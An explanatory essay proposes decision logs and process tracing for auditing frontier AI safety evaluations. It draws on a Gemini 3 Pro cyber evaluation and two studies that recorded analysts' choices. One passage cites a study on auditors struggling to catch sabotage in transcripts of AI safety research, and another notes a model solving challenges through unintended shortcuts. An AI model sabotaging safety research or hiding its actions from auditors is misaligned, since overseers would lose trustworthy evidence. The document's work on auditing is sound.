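# Recording analysts' decisions as an audit method for AI safety evaluations

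## Safety evaluations, the choices inside them, and process tracing

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or tends to behave harmfully. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests before release, often with help from outside testers, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Several of these companies have published thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back.

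Every evaluation involves choices by analysts, meaning anyone, human or AI agent, who designs, runs, scores or reports it. Readers of the published result see few of these choices. Decision researchers study how people reach choices using a method called process tracing. They collect data on the steps that lead to a choice as those steps happen, rather than relying on the choice alone. They have applied the method to experts at work, in one case recording forty builders of statistical models action by action. It is still an open question whether this kind of recording would suit the teams that test frontier models, and what an outside auditor could learn from it.

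### From a question to a published sentence

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity test that is easy to follow from beginning to end. The company tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could help attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It calls the threshold for this a "critical capability level" (CCL).

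Nobody can test that question directly, so the team first turned it into something testable. They went through ten or more of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, each with one or two specialists, and estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. This work gave them four skills to test: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. Different attacks or different specialists might have produced a different list.

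The team then chose its tasks, concentrating on the 12 "hard" challenges among the 50 that Google DeepMind had developed with an outside partner. It also built 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks with several stages, because it expected models to outgrow the 12. It retired the other cybersecurity tests from its earlier reports because they added little information.

The team also had to choose which version of the model to test. It tried several during development and published the cybersecurity score of the final one. The full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests in the same report, however, ran on "a similar earlier version", with limited further testing of the final model to check for changes that would call for a full repeat.

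A model under test works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Here the scaffold prompted Gemini to make and adjust plans, and let it run commands and scripts and search the web. The scaffold and the number of attempts are both part of what evaluators call elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

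That range matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a model succeeds at some challenge once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which comes to about 10% for ten tries and 87% for 200. The same model would probably fail the challenge under one setting and pass it under the other. (For a test of danger, the larger number is the more cautious choice, since attackers can try again too.)

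Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 using a shortcut the designers did not intend. The team could have excluded those two and reported 9. Its experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and kept them in the count.

Scoring rules can also differ from task to task within a single evaluation. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks in its tests of machine-learning research skill because they needed internet access. For most of the others, it repeatedly sampled 16 of 24 runs and took the best score in each sample. For one task it used the average instead, because the model could not see its own scores on that task and so could not have picked its best attempt.

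A score of eleven out of twelve put Gemini 3 Pro above an "alert threshold", a lower line meant to warn that the critical level may be close. But preliminary results on the 13 new challenges showed no complete solutions. Cybersecurity experts reviewed both sets of results, and the published verdict was "CCL not reached". That verdict depends heavily on the new challenges and on the rule that only a complete attack counts, which gives an attack that fails at the last stage the same score as one that never starts.

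Other developers' verdicts also depend on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the company's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns replacing rare expert talent, and adds that Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty". In a separate case, OpenAI weighed test results and expert assessments and concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Concluding that a model falls short of a threshold places the burden of proof differently from concluding that a capability cannot be ruled out, and a team with intermediate evidence might defend either conclusion.

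The last choice is what to report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a curve across levels of reasoning effort, though it could have given a single score. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards. It took its comparison figures from recent snapshots of older models, so they may differ from the figures it published when those models came out. To forecast how violations would change after release, OpenAI ran significance tests at the 10% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, and found two significant changes. With a stricter rule, it might have found only one or none.

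The companies disclosed all of these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard because many reports lack basic details of method. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses that standard to assess three of the more detailed reports of the time, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on listing elicitation conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

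### Analysts' degrees of freedom

Statisticians and psychologists call the flexibility that such choices give an analyst "researcher degrees of freedom" or "analysts' degrees of freedom." The combination of choices can determine the result even if each choice is defensible and the analyst is honest.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the system prompt, the anchor's distance and presentation, the question and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Depending on these choices, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even have picked three models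 from different families that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check.

Each of the 2,430 versions is a branch, which is one complete combination of choices, whether or not anyone carries it out. A multiverse analysis computes the result under every reasonable combination to see how much the choices matter. Most published work contains only one branch. The problem also occurs outside AI. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a 2026 paper, draws on a study in which 42 research teams analysed the same immigration data and reported estimates that differed along ideological lines.

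Vaccaro thinks publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others reproduce only the final analysis and leaves out the prompts, models and settings that the researcher tried and dropped. She proposes preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a plan before they collect data. Researchers could still explore first and then register whichever approach worked best, so her template asks how many prompts they tried in pilot tests and which models they tested. She grants that dishonest researchers can still lie. Even honest ones would be answering partly from memory unless they had kept notes.

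Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, show that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions about what a score measures. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify those assumptions. Such a card would show what the team settled on, but not the order in which it reached those decisions, which process tracing was designed to capture.

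### Process tracing in decision research

For a long time, decision researchers studied only people's choices, such as which gambles they accepted, and fitted formulas that predicted those choices. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) dates the practice to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and notes that choices were sufficient for testing such formulas. Choices alone became less adequate in the second half of the twentieth century, when psychologists began to model the mental steps behind them.

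People can reach the same choice by different steps. Two people might rent the same flat, for example, after one compared every flat on price, size and location and the other ruled out everything above a certain rent and took the first that remained. A researcher couldn't work out which method either person used from the choice alone, but might be able to from the order in which they looked things up. By the 1970s researchers were recording such steps. They pinned information to boards and watched what people consulted, or asked people to think aloud, saying what they were thinking while they worked on a problem in logic or chess.

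Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues define process-tracing data as observations that unfold over time and come before the decision. They sort the methods into four groups:

- reports by the person, such as thinking aloud or listing the considerations that came to mind;
- movements, including which items someone opens on a screen, the path of the mouse, and where the eyes rest and for how long;
- bodily measures such as pupil size, heart rate, sweating and the tension of facial muscles;
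- recordings of brain activity.

They also compare each method's time resolution and its risk of distorting the process under study. Part of that risk is reactivity, which means that people may behave differently because someone is recording them or asking them to explain. For most of the methods, nobody has systematically measured the size of the distortion.

An auditor has little use for an evaluator's heart rate. The movement data have a close counterpart in evaluation work, though, in the commands an analyst types, the files they change and the settings they edit, all of which software can capture without interrupting anyone. Stated reasons correspond to the spoken reports. They cost more effort to collect, and how far to trust them is a question in its own right. (Political scientists use the name "process tracing" for a different method, in which they follow the chain of causes within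 a single historical case.)

### Decision logs and run logs

AI evaluations already produce many records, but few of them cover the analysts' decisions. A run log is an automatic record of the settings, the model's outputs and actions, and the scores from one evaluation run. A decision log is a time-stamped record of the analysts' choices, ideally with the options they rejected and their reasons.

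The two shortcuts in the Gemini test show the difference between run logs and decision logs. The run logs would hold the transcripts in which the model found the shortcuts. The decision to count both solves belongs in a decision log, along with the alternative of excluding them and the reason for counting them, which was that the model could probably have solved the challenges without the shortcuts. Google DeepMind published all three, so its report in effect contains one entry of a decision log. For the number of attempts, it published a range and a general rule. An auditor would want to know who set the number for each challenge and whether they had already seen results.

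Run logs can reveal some decisions indirectly. If a folder holds runs with three different prompts and the report covers one, somebody chose what to report, though the folder may not show who or why. Finding such decisions also requires someone to read the logs. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper, log analysis has not become standard because doing it well takes time and money and there is too little accountability for skipping it.

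The closest thing to a specification for a decision log comes from software engineering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, published in 2026, recommends that records of an AI agent's work preserve the inputs to each decision, the action selected, and any rejected alternatives the system represented. When someone excludes a run, it advises keeping the raw run, the reason for excluding it, the name of whoever owned the decision, and any attempt that replaced it. It also warns that recording every fragment of output yields thousands of events without showing where anyone made a decision, so a useful log has to mark the decisions.

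### Four questions for any record

The sequence of choices that leads to a reported result, as far as the records show it, is the decision trail. Four questions can be put to any such trail, whether it comes from a psychology experiment, an AI laboratory or an accounting firm:

1. What did the analysts do, and in what order?
2. Would another choice have changed the result?
3. Why did they choose as they did?
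4. Is the record complete and unaltered?

Order matters because the same decision can mean different things depending on when it was made. A team that stops after ten failed attempts may have planned only ten, or it may have planned 200 and let the failures change the test. The final tally is the same in both cases.

A log can list the alternatives to a choice, but someone still has to compute them to find out whether they would have changed the result. Sometimes this takes little work. For example, excluding the two shortcuts lowers Gemini 3 Pro's score from eleven to nine. That would probably not have altered the verdict, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold, under an earlier version of the framework, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved only six. Testing a different scaffold would require new runs on a model version the company may no longer keep available.

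The reasons for a decision have to come from the analysts themselves or be inferred from what they did. It is harder to show that a record is complete than to show that it has not been altered. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable, but it does not capture a trial run on an unmonitored machine or a decision two colleagues made in an unrecorded conversation.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded a safety-evaluation team's own decisions in this way. The closest is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which logged the file changes and terminal commands of a single researcher running AI safety experiments, but not the researcher's private reasoning or conversations with coding agents.

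## Forty choice modellers recorded action by action

A larger record of analysts' decisions exists in choice modelling, a branch of statistics that transport planners and economists use to study what people want. A choice model uses the options people picked and passed over to estimate how much weight they give to each feature. Willingness to pay is the amount people would pay for an improvement in one feature, and modellers usually calculate it by dividing the weight on that feature by the weight on cost.

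In *Understanding the decision-making process of choice modellers*, Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess (2025) gave forty choice modellers the same data and the same question, and had them work in a computer game that recorded their actions. Modellers often reach different answers from identical data, and the researchers wanted to see where their analyses diverged.

### The task and the record

Each player read that a colleague needed help with a survey about where people want to live. The 2,430 respondents had each chosen four times among three neighbourhoods, labelled A, B and C, which makes 9,720 observed choices. The neighbourhoods differed in walking time to a grocery store and to public transport, distance from the city centre, street noise, green space, and monthly housing cost, which could fall or rise by up to €150. Players also had each respondent's age, gender, city, job status, and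 home and car ownership. They had 45 minutes to estimate willingness to pay for less noise. According to the instructions, policymakers would use the estimate in urban planning.

The researchers recruited players at two conferences and online. Of these players, 58% had more than five years' experience in choice modelling, and the same share had taught or assisted on a course.

The game divided the work into four phases, and players could go back to an earlier phase whenever they liked.

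| Phase | What players could do | Options | What the game stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive analysis | Read summaries, draw charts, delete or fill in missing values | 15 tools | Player, time, tool |
| Model specification | Pick a type of model and its settings | 34 buttons, menus and checklists | Player, time, model type, every setting |
| Outcome interpretation | Check how well a model fits, calculate willingness to pay, compare models | 18 options | Player, time, option |
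| Reporting | Choose the final model or models and write a few sentences | Free text | Models chosen, text |

The stored settings for each model covered which of the six attributes the player included, whether each attribute had one weight or a separate weight for each neighbourhood, and whether it was mathematically transformed. They also covered any link between an attribute and a respondent characteristic, such as noise mattering more to older people. The counts of tool use imply roughly 3,000 recorded actions, or about 76 per player.

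None of these fields records why a player took an action. Players explained their decisions only in the short report at the end, whereas other researchers have asked analysts to justify each step in writing as they take it.

### Telemetry as process tracing

Nova and colleagues call their recording telemetry, meaning that software automatically collects data on people's actions while they work. Within process tracing, telemetry belongs with the movement data. It most resembles the information board, on which participants opened envelopes to read the cards inside. Later versions of the board put the cards behind cells on a screen and also recorded timing. Clicking on a histogram in the game is much like opening an envelope.

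The game also records decisions made along the way, whereas a participant opening envelopes only gathers information before making a single choice at the end. Many clicks in the game change the analysis, such as deleting incomplete rows or adding a variable. The record therefore contains dozens of intermediate decisions and whatever the player looked at before making them, which is closer to what an auditor would want than a record of reading alone.

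Telemetry doesn't interrupt players, but the design of the game can still affect what they do. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues warn that an information board's layout may influence how people search it. Histograms accounted for 19% of all actions in the first phase of the game. Modellers may have used them that often because they like histograms, or because the game had a button for them.

### A closed set of branches

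Players could choose from three families of model. Multinomial logit is the simplest. It gives each option a score, *V*, by adding up its weighted features, and predicts that people choose option *i* with probability exp(*Vᵢ*) / Σ exp(*Vⱼ*), where the sum runs over all the options. Everyone has the same weights unless the modeller lets them depend on a characteristic such as age. Mixed logit lets the weights vary from person to person according to a statistical distribution. Latent class models assume that the population contains a few groups with different tastes, and estimate each person's chance of belonging to each group.

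A computer can estimate a multinomial logit model while the player waits. The other two families take longer, so Nova and colleagues estimated 78,604 mixed logit models and 8,832 latent class models in advance, and the game looked up the stored results when a player asked for one. To keep the number manageable, they limited mixed logit models to two varying weights and latent class models to three groups, and included all six attributes in every model in both families.

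The researchers knew every branch for these two families before anyone started playing, so a logged choice is easy to interpret. If a player lets the weight on noise vary and keeps the weight on cost fixed, the researchers know which alternatives she passed up and can look up what each would have produced. They also know that the same entry in another player's log refers to the same model. If she had written her own code, somebody would have had to read it to find out what she did, and nobody could have listed everything she might have done instead.

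The multinomial logit menu was also closed, but it had far too many combinations to compute in advance. A player could leave an attribute out or include it in one of 36 ways (two kinds of weight × three mathematical forms × six settings for links to respondents' characteristics). Each of the six attributes therefore had 37 settings, and the player could also choose whether to add constants for the neighbourhoods. If every setting can go with every other, there are 2 × 37⁶ combinations, or about five billion. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* that the number of possible specifications grows quickly, even with few variables.

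With 87,436 stored results, part of a multiverse analysis would be easy. One could list the willingness to pay from every stored model and see where each player's answer falls. Nova and colleagues published no such list. Their game could provide much of the evidence needed to tell whether another choice would have changed the result, but their study mostly compares how well models fit.

Some recorded choices may have had no effect. The results were stored before anyone played, so a player's treatment of missing values could have changed the results they saw only if the researchers had prepared a separate set for each treatment. The researchers describe only one set. An auditor reading such a log would need to know which choices could change the results.

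Other choices matter regardless of what the player was thinking. In a mixed logit model, for example, a modeller can give the weight on cost a normal distribution. Some of that distribution lies very close to zero, and dividing by values that close to zero leaves average willingness to pay undefined. Nova and colleagues point out this problem, and anyone with the log could find every affected model by searching a single field.

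### What the players did

All but two of the forty modellers started with a multinomial logit model. Only four started with what looks like the obvious first model, which includes all six attributes in their plain form. The modellers specified about 11 models each, including those whose estimation failed, and most tried at least one of the more complex families. In the end, 55% reported a multinomial logit model, 32.5% a latent class model and 12.5% a mixed logit model.

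The estimated value of noise reduction depended on the model family. Multinomial and mixed logit models consistently gave a positive value, but latent class models gave a negative one for some groups, which would mean that those residents would pay for more noise. A policymaker could therefore draw different conclusions depending on which player wrote the report.

Some models could not be used to calculate willingness to pay for quiet, which requires both noise and cost as variables. About 12% of the multinomial logit specifications left out noise and 11% left out cost. Players presumably used these models as intermediate steps, perhaps to see how much a variable contributed. Someone who read only the final reports would not know these models existed.

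Returns to the data after modelling had begun made up only 2.5% of transitions. This percentage counts steps, not people, so it doesn't support Nova and colleagues' conclusion that few modellers reanalysed the data. If it refers to all of the roughly 3,000 recorded steps, there were about 75 returns, or nearly two per player. These could have come from a handful of players or from almost all of them.

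The researchers then compared each player's first and final models on several measures of fit. Thirty players had improved and ten had not. According to Nova and colleagues, the thirty explored the data more thoroughly, compared models more often, and were more likely to return to the data after seeing results. They write in the abstract that players who worked this way "consistently achieved superior model fit and parsimony" (parsimony means avoiding needless complexity).

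### How sequence mining works

To find typical ways of working, Nova and colleagues used cSPADE, an algorithm that searches many sequences for common patterns. They set the minimum support, the share of sequences that must contain a pattern, at 70%, so a pattern had to appear in the logs of at least 28 of the 40 players.

Here is an invented example with five players, where D stands for looking at the data, M for specifying a model and O for inspecting its output:

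| Player | Logged steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | D D M O M |
| 2 | D M O O M |
| 3 | D M M O |
| 4 | M O D M |
| 5 | D M O M |

The pattern "M, then O, then M", in which someone builds a model, checks it and builds another, occurs in every log except player 3's. Its support is 80%, so the algorithm keeps it. SPMF's *Mining Frequent Sequential Patterns Using the SPADE Algorithm* explains that the steps of a pattern need not be adjacent, so player 4's log counts even though a look at the data comes between the output and the next model. (The user can limit the gap.) The pattern "O, then D" occurs only in player 4's log, so its support is 20% and the algorithm drops it.

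The researchers then counted how often each player showed each surviving pattern and used t-tests to compare the averages of the thirty who improved with those of the ten who didn't. A t-test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the two groups had the same underlying average.

The 70% rule is itself an analyst's choice. Nova and colleagues reasonably wanted to filter out noise in a fairly small sample, but Buchta's documentation for one cSPADE package gives a default of 10%. A high threshold suits the study of common habits but would be a poor choice for an audit. If one analyst in forty reran an experiment until it gave a convenient answer, that pattern would have a support of 2.5%, and the threshold would remove it at the first step.

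The published results also don't fit the rule. Four of the sequences that Nova and colleagues list as significant include a step that fewer than 28 players took. One consists of two failed models in a row, yet only 16 players had a failed model. Either the researchers applied a different threshold to these sequences or some of the counts are wrong.

One listed pattern runs from output to data to a new model. If the rule did hold for the remaining patterns, this one had at least 70% support, so at least 28 of the 40 players must have returned to the data after seeing results, which contradicts "few modellers".

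### Do good habits produce better models?

The published comparison lists 20 differences between the two groups under a heading that gives their p-values as below 0.05, although one is 0.055. Nova and colleagues don't say how many comparisons they ran to get these 20. The number matters because about five in every hundred tests will come out below 0.05 by chance when there is no real difference. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Three of the listed differences would meet the corrected threshold if they ran only these 20 tests, but none would if they ran 100.

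In 19 of the 20 differences, the improvers did more of whatever was being counted. The labels suggest that the researchers compared raw totals. If so, people who worked longer or faster may have done more of everything and also ended up with better models. Some players asked for extra time, which could have had the same effect. The group that did not improve had only ten people, so one or two unusual players could change its average substantially.

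The study's first preprint gives a more direct reason for doubt, because some of its findings were reversed in the published version. Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess (2024), under the same title, ran a similar analysis when 24 players had finished. Judging by the signs of the t-values, the players who improved had spent less time on histograms and looked less often at the Akaike Information Criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity. In the published version, improvers did more of both. In the preprint, consecutive failed models were typical of players who did not improve, and the researchers described those players as consistently failing and then retreating to simpler models. In the published version, consecutive failures were more common among improvers, and the researchers interpreted them as a sign of "continued effort" and learning.

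Both readings are plausible, because a person who fails twice in a row may be struggling or attempting something difficult, and a log of clicks looks the same in either case. The researchers had no stated reasons from the modellers to check their interpretation against, so they changed their explanation when the correlation changed.

Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, argue that process tracing works best when researchers start with clear hypotheses about the process. Their example is a theory of how people choose between gambles, which implied that people would look at the worst possible outcome more often and for longer than at the best. When researchers tested predictions of this kind, the data mostly contradicted the theory. Nova and colleagues instead searched for patterns first and explained them afterwards.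 This is a sensible start in a field with no earlier recordings, but it produces ideas to test on new players rather than evidence that a habit works. An auditor could avoid the problem by writing down in advance what would look suspicious, such as extra runs that occur only after unwelcome scores.

### What "improvement" measures

A player's improvement depends as much on the first model as on the last. The basic measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the choices people made. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit. A model that treats the three neighbourhoods as equally likely scores 9,720 × ln(1/3), or about −10,679.

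Suppose one player starts with a model that includes only noise and cost, scores −10,100, and works up to a model that scores −9,600. Another player starts with that same −9,600 model, tries ten alternatives, finds none better and reports the first. Both players give policymakers the same answer. The study would put the first player in the group that improved and the second in the group that didn't, even though the second began with better judgement and checked it thoroughly.

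Adding variables to a model also never lowers its best attainable log-likelihood. The Akaike criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *L* the likelihood, adds a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower values are better. But with 9,720 observations, a useful variable easily improves the fit enough to outweigh that penalty. Since 36 of the 40 players started with something other than the full plain model, many of them could probably have improved on their first model easily.

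Also, a model that fits the same 9,720 choices better does not necessarily give a more accurate value for noise. The data came, with some modifications, from a survey of real people, and nobody knows the true value. *Understanding the Decision-making Process of Discrete Choice Modellers*, by Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess, sets out an early plan for the game that included a separate block for validating results. The finished game has no such phase, so players had no set way to check a model against choices that had not been used to fit it.

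### Gaps in a complete log

Missing values are a good test of the record, because every player had to deal with them and the game logged what they did. Of the forty players, 29 deleted missing values and 13 replaced them. Nova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method players used "remains unclear", and add that the two groups may overlap. At least two players must be in both groups, since 29 and 13 add up to 42. The exact number could be counted from the log, which records a player identifier and a time for each action.

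The rest of the uncertainty would be harder to remove, because the log records what these players did and in what order, but not why. A player might have deleted incomplete rows because there were few of them, out of habit, or because the software offered a button for it. Someone who did both might have changed their mind or just been trying out the tools.

The record was also incomplete because two of the forty never submitted a report, so the researchers inferred their final models by picking ones that came late in the session and performed well. Choosing models partly on performance makes these players more likely to count as having improved, which is the outcome the researchers then try to explain. Two people are unlikely to change the overall results, although they could matter more if they replaced members of the group of ten. Even a log of every click may not identify the result an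 analyst endorses, so somebody has to declare it.

The paper itself gives two figures for multinomial logit's share of final reports. The figure is 55% in the results section, which matches 22 of 40 players, but 63% in the discussion of limits. Nova and colleagues had already used 63% in the first preprint, which had 24 reports, so they probably didn't update it. A reader of the published paper could notice the conflict but would need the earlier draft to explain it. The table of tool use has a similar slip. Its entries for viewing the log-likelihood and calculating willingness to pay are identical, but the text gives a different percentage for the log-likelihood.

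### The limits of the game

Nova and colleagues acknowledge that their own ideas about modelling shaped the menu, and that it was narrower than the tools modellers normally use. For example, players had to place the noise levels "none", "little", "medium" and "high" on a numerical scale instead of treating them as four separate categories, so in the plain linear form each step up had the same effect. Some players said the options kept them from trying more complex models. The 45-minute limit may also have pushed people towards simple models, so multinomial logit's popularity could reflect the time limit more than modellers' usual preferences.

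Players knew that the researchers were studying their decisions and may have tried to look diligent. Conscientious modellers are supposed to return to the data, and the researchers say they can't tell whether players would have done so unobserved. They kept the data anonymous to reduce the pressure. They had no unrecorded comparison group, so the size of any effect from being recorded is unknown, though other studies have measured such effects for other kinds of recording. In a second preprint, which covered all forty players, Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess (2024) also said that the sample size limits how far the results generalise. They dropped that sentence from the published version but still called for larger samples.

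Safety evaluations differ from the game in four ways that would make their logs harder to read:

- **The menu is open.** Evaluators write their own prompts, tasks and scaffolds, so nobody can list all the branches, let alone compute them. A few decisions, such as the number of attempts or whether to count a disputed success, do come close to a setting on a menu.
- **There is no shared dataset.** Forty people analysed the same choices, which made it possible to see when somebody did something unusual. An evaluation usually has one team, and that team produces its own data as it goes. A change of prompt on Tuesday alters the results available on Wednesday.
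- **The work happens in many places.** The game captured everything because players could do nothing outside it, apart from thinking. Evaluators use terminals, notebooks, chat channels, meetings and AI agents, and a recording exercise for them would have to join these sources together.
- **The answer has consequences for the people producing it.** No player gained anything from a high or low value for noise, and no one had a motive to keep a model out of the log. An evaluator may have one, because the result could delay a release that their employer is counting on.

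## Analysts asked to justify each step as they took it

The choice-modelling game recorded what forty modellers did, but the modellers were never asked why. In an earlier study, *Same data, different conclusions*, Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues (2021) gave analysts one dataset and two hypotheses, stored every command the analysts ran, and asked for their reasons as they worked.

The data came from Edge, an invitation-only online forum for scientific debate. They consisted of 7,975 comments written between 1996 and 2014 by 728 people, 128 of them women. The first hypothesis was that a woman participates more actively in a discussion when more women are in it. The second was that people of higher status are more verbose. The researchers let the analysts decide how to measure participation, status and verbosity. Status, for example, could mean job title, number of citations, the ranking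 of someone's university, or a combination of these.

The researchers picked these two hypotheses from eleven in a pilot study, partly because the pilot teams' results for them had been especially far apart. The disagreement they later found is therefore probably larger than for a typical research question.

### What DataExplained recorded

The researchers built a platform called DataExplained on top of RStudio, a widely used program for statistical work in the language R. Analysts worked in a web browser and could get the data only there. The recording went as follows:

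1. The analyst ran commands as usual. The platform stored each one, including those that never reached the final script.
2. When the analyst felt that a series of commands formed a self-contained block, or when the commands reached a certain number, the platform prompted for an explanation.
3. The analyst answered four questions about the block: what they had done, what conditions the block needed in order to run, which alternatives they had considered (with the advantages and disadvantages of each), and why they chose the option they did.
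4. To jog their memory, analysts could go back to any block and restore the workspace as it had been at that point.
5. At the end, the platform laid out all the blocks in the order the analyst had run them. The analyst then redrew this chain to show how the work had really developed, for instance by adding a loop where they had tried several approaches to one problem.

One analyst explained that they had analyzed the data with and without a mathematical transformation and would report the untransformed version, because the transformation barely improved the diagnostic plots and made the results harder to interpret. This short explanation includes the rejected option, the evidence and the reason, which is most of what a decision log needs.

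Analysts gave their reasons after running the commands, though, and usually after seeing the output. Someone who dropped a variable because it spoiled a result could still give a technical justification. The command log is a partial check because it shows whether analysts ran the alternatives they mention and what else they ran. It can't show whether they thought of an alternative when they made the decision or only when prompted for one on screen.

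Interpreting the answers also took judgement. A separate group of coders labelled them using a scheme of 31 codes. Two coders who had developed the scheme together agreed on 72% of labels, but agreement fell to 52.6% when two more joined. The researchers used the labels to build a general model of how analysts move back and forth between their beliefs, the data and intermediate results, not to explain why analysts' estimates differed.

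### More than half the analysts dropped

Forty-nine people submitted analyses, but only 23 supplied both enough detail and code that reproduced their results. Those 23 contributed 37 reports, at most one per person for each hypothesis. Research assistants and statisticians found errors in eight reports, which left 29 analyses by 19 analysts, 14 for the first hypothesis and 15 for the second.

Of the 49, 26 failed the first check, although the platform had stored their commands and prompted them for explanations. Schweinsberg and colleagues don't say how many failed for lack of detail and how many because of their code. Either could happen even with good recording, because people may answer a prompt unhelpfully, and commands may not run again if a file or setting they depended on has changed. An auditor who receives such a record should rerun it and read the explanations while the team is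 still around to fix the gaps.

The researchers attribute the small final sample partly to the size of the task, which included explaining every decision. The 19 analysts who remained had an average of 6.5 years' experience in data analysis. They may also have been unusually patient or careful, so their records could be better than those an ordinary team would produce.

### Opposite answers from the same comments

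No two analysts tested a hypothesis in exactly the same way, and their results differed in direction as well as size:

| Result | First hypothesis (women's participation) | Second hypothesis (status and verbosity) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, in the predicted direction | 9 | 4 |
| Not significant, in the predicted direction | 0 | 3 |
| Not significant, in the opposite direction | 2 | 4 |
| Significant, in the opposite direction | 3 | 3 |

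(One of the 15 analyses of the second hypothesis used a measure that has no direction.)

Analysts disagreed about women's participation partly because they answered different questions. One analyst counted all the comments by women in a conversation and found a correlation of 0.87 with the number of women in it. But more women will usually write more comments in total, even if each woman writes no more than before. Two others counted each woman's comments separately, which is closer to the wording of the hypothesis, and both got negative estimates. All three analyses passed the error checks.

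The analyst with the 0.87 correlation also treated each of the 7,975 comments as a separate observation. Both variables describe a whole conversation, so a conversation with fifty comments counted fifty times. This made the evidence look far stronger than it was. Schweinsberg and colleagues converted every result to a z-score, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. A result counts as significant if its z-score is above about 2 or below about -2. This analyst's z-score was 106, while the median for the hypothesis was 7.

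A z-score depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data behind it, so the scores show how differently the analysts would have judged the evidence, not how far apart their estimated effects were. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a later comparison of such studies, excluded this study for that reason.

An earlier project produced less extreme disagreement. Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, 69% of the teams found a significant effect in that direction and none found one in the opposite direction. Those teams had no choice about what to measure, and Schweinsberg and colleagues think that leaving the definitions open contributed to the reversals in their own project. That is plausible, but comparing the two projects can't establish it, because Schweinsberg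 and colleagues also selected hypotheses on which pilot teams had disagreed.

### Separating definitions from statistics

The researchers ran a multiverse analysis with a tool called Boba to find out which choices mattered. They combined the options that the analysts had used at each decision point in every possible way. They then removed combinations that could not work, such as a method for yes-or-no outcomes applied to a continuous measure, and those that put the same variable on both sides of the comparison. Finally, they computed a z-score for each remaining combination and measured how well each choice predicted the z-score.

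A grid with two choices is enough to show the method. The z-scores are invented, and cases A and B are two possible sets of results.

| How the analyst measures status | Adjusts for academic discipline? | z-score, case A | z-score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rank | No | −2 | −2 |
| Job rank | Yes | −1 | 2 |
| Citations | No | 2 | 2 |
| Citations | Yes | 3 | −2 |

In case A, the two branches that use job rank average −1.5 and the two that use citations average 2.5, a gap of 4. Adjusting for discipline raises the average only from 0 to 1. The squared distances of the four scores from their mean of 0.5 add up to 17. The definition of status accounts for 16 of the 17, or 94% of the variation, and the adjustment accounts for the other 6%. In this case, it is fair to say the definition mattered much more than the statistical choice.

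In case B, the results average 0 under each measure of status, and also with and without the adjustment. Each choice explains 0% of the variation on its own, but changing either one flips the result, so predicting the outcome requires knowing both choices.

The real multiverse looked more like case B. For the first hypothesis, the way analysts measured the number of women explained 2.6% of the variation in z-scores, the definition of participation explained 0.7%, and the type of statistical model 0.3%. For the second, the definition of status explained 4.5% and no other single choice reached 1%. The best pair of choices for either hypothesis explained 11.6%. (These percentages include a small correction for the number of options.)

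The researchers also compared the whole spread of z-scores under each option, not only the averages. For the first hypothesis, about women's participation, the two definitions ranked first and second, well ahead of the choice of model or control variables. For the second hypothesis, the definition of status ranked first, but the definition of verbosity ranked fourth, behind the unit of analysis (comments or people, for example) and the mathematical transformation of the data. The claim that definitions matter more than statistics therefore fits the first hypothesis better than the second.

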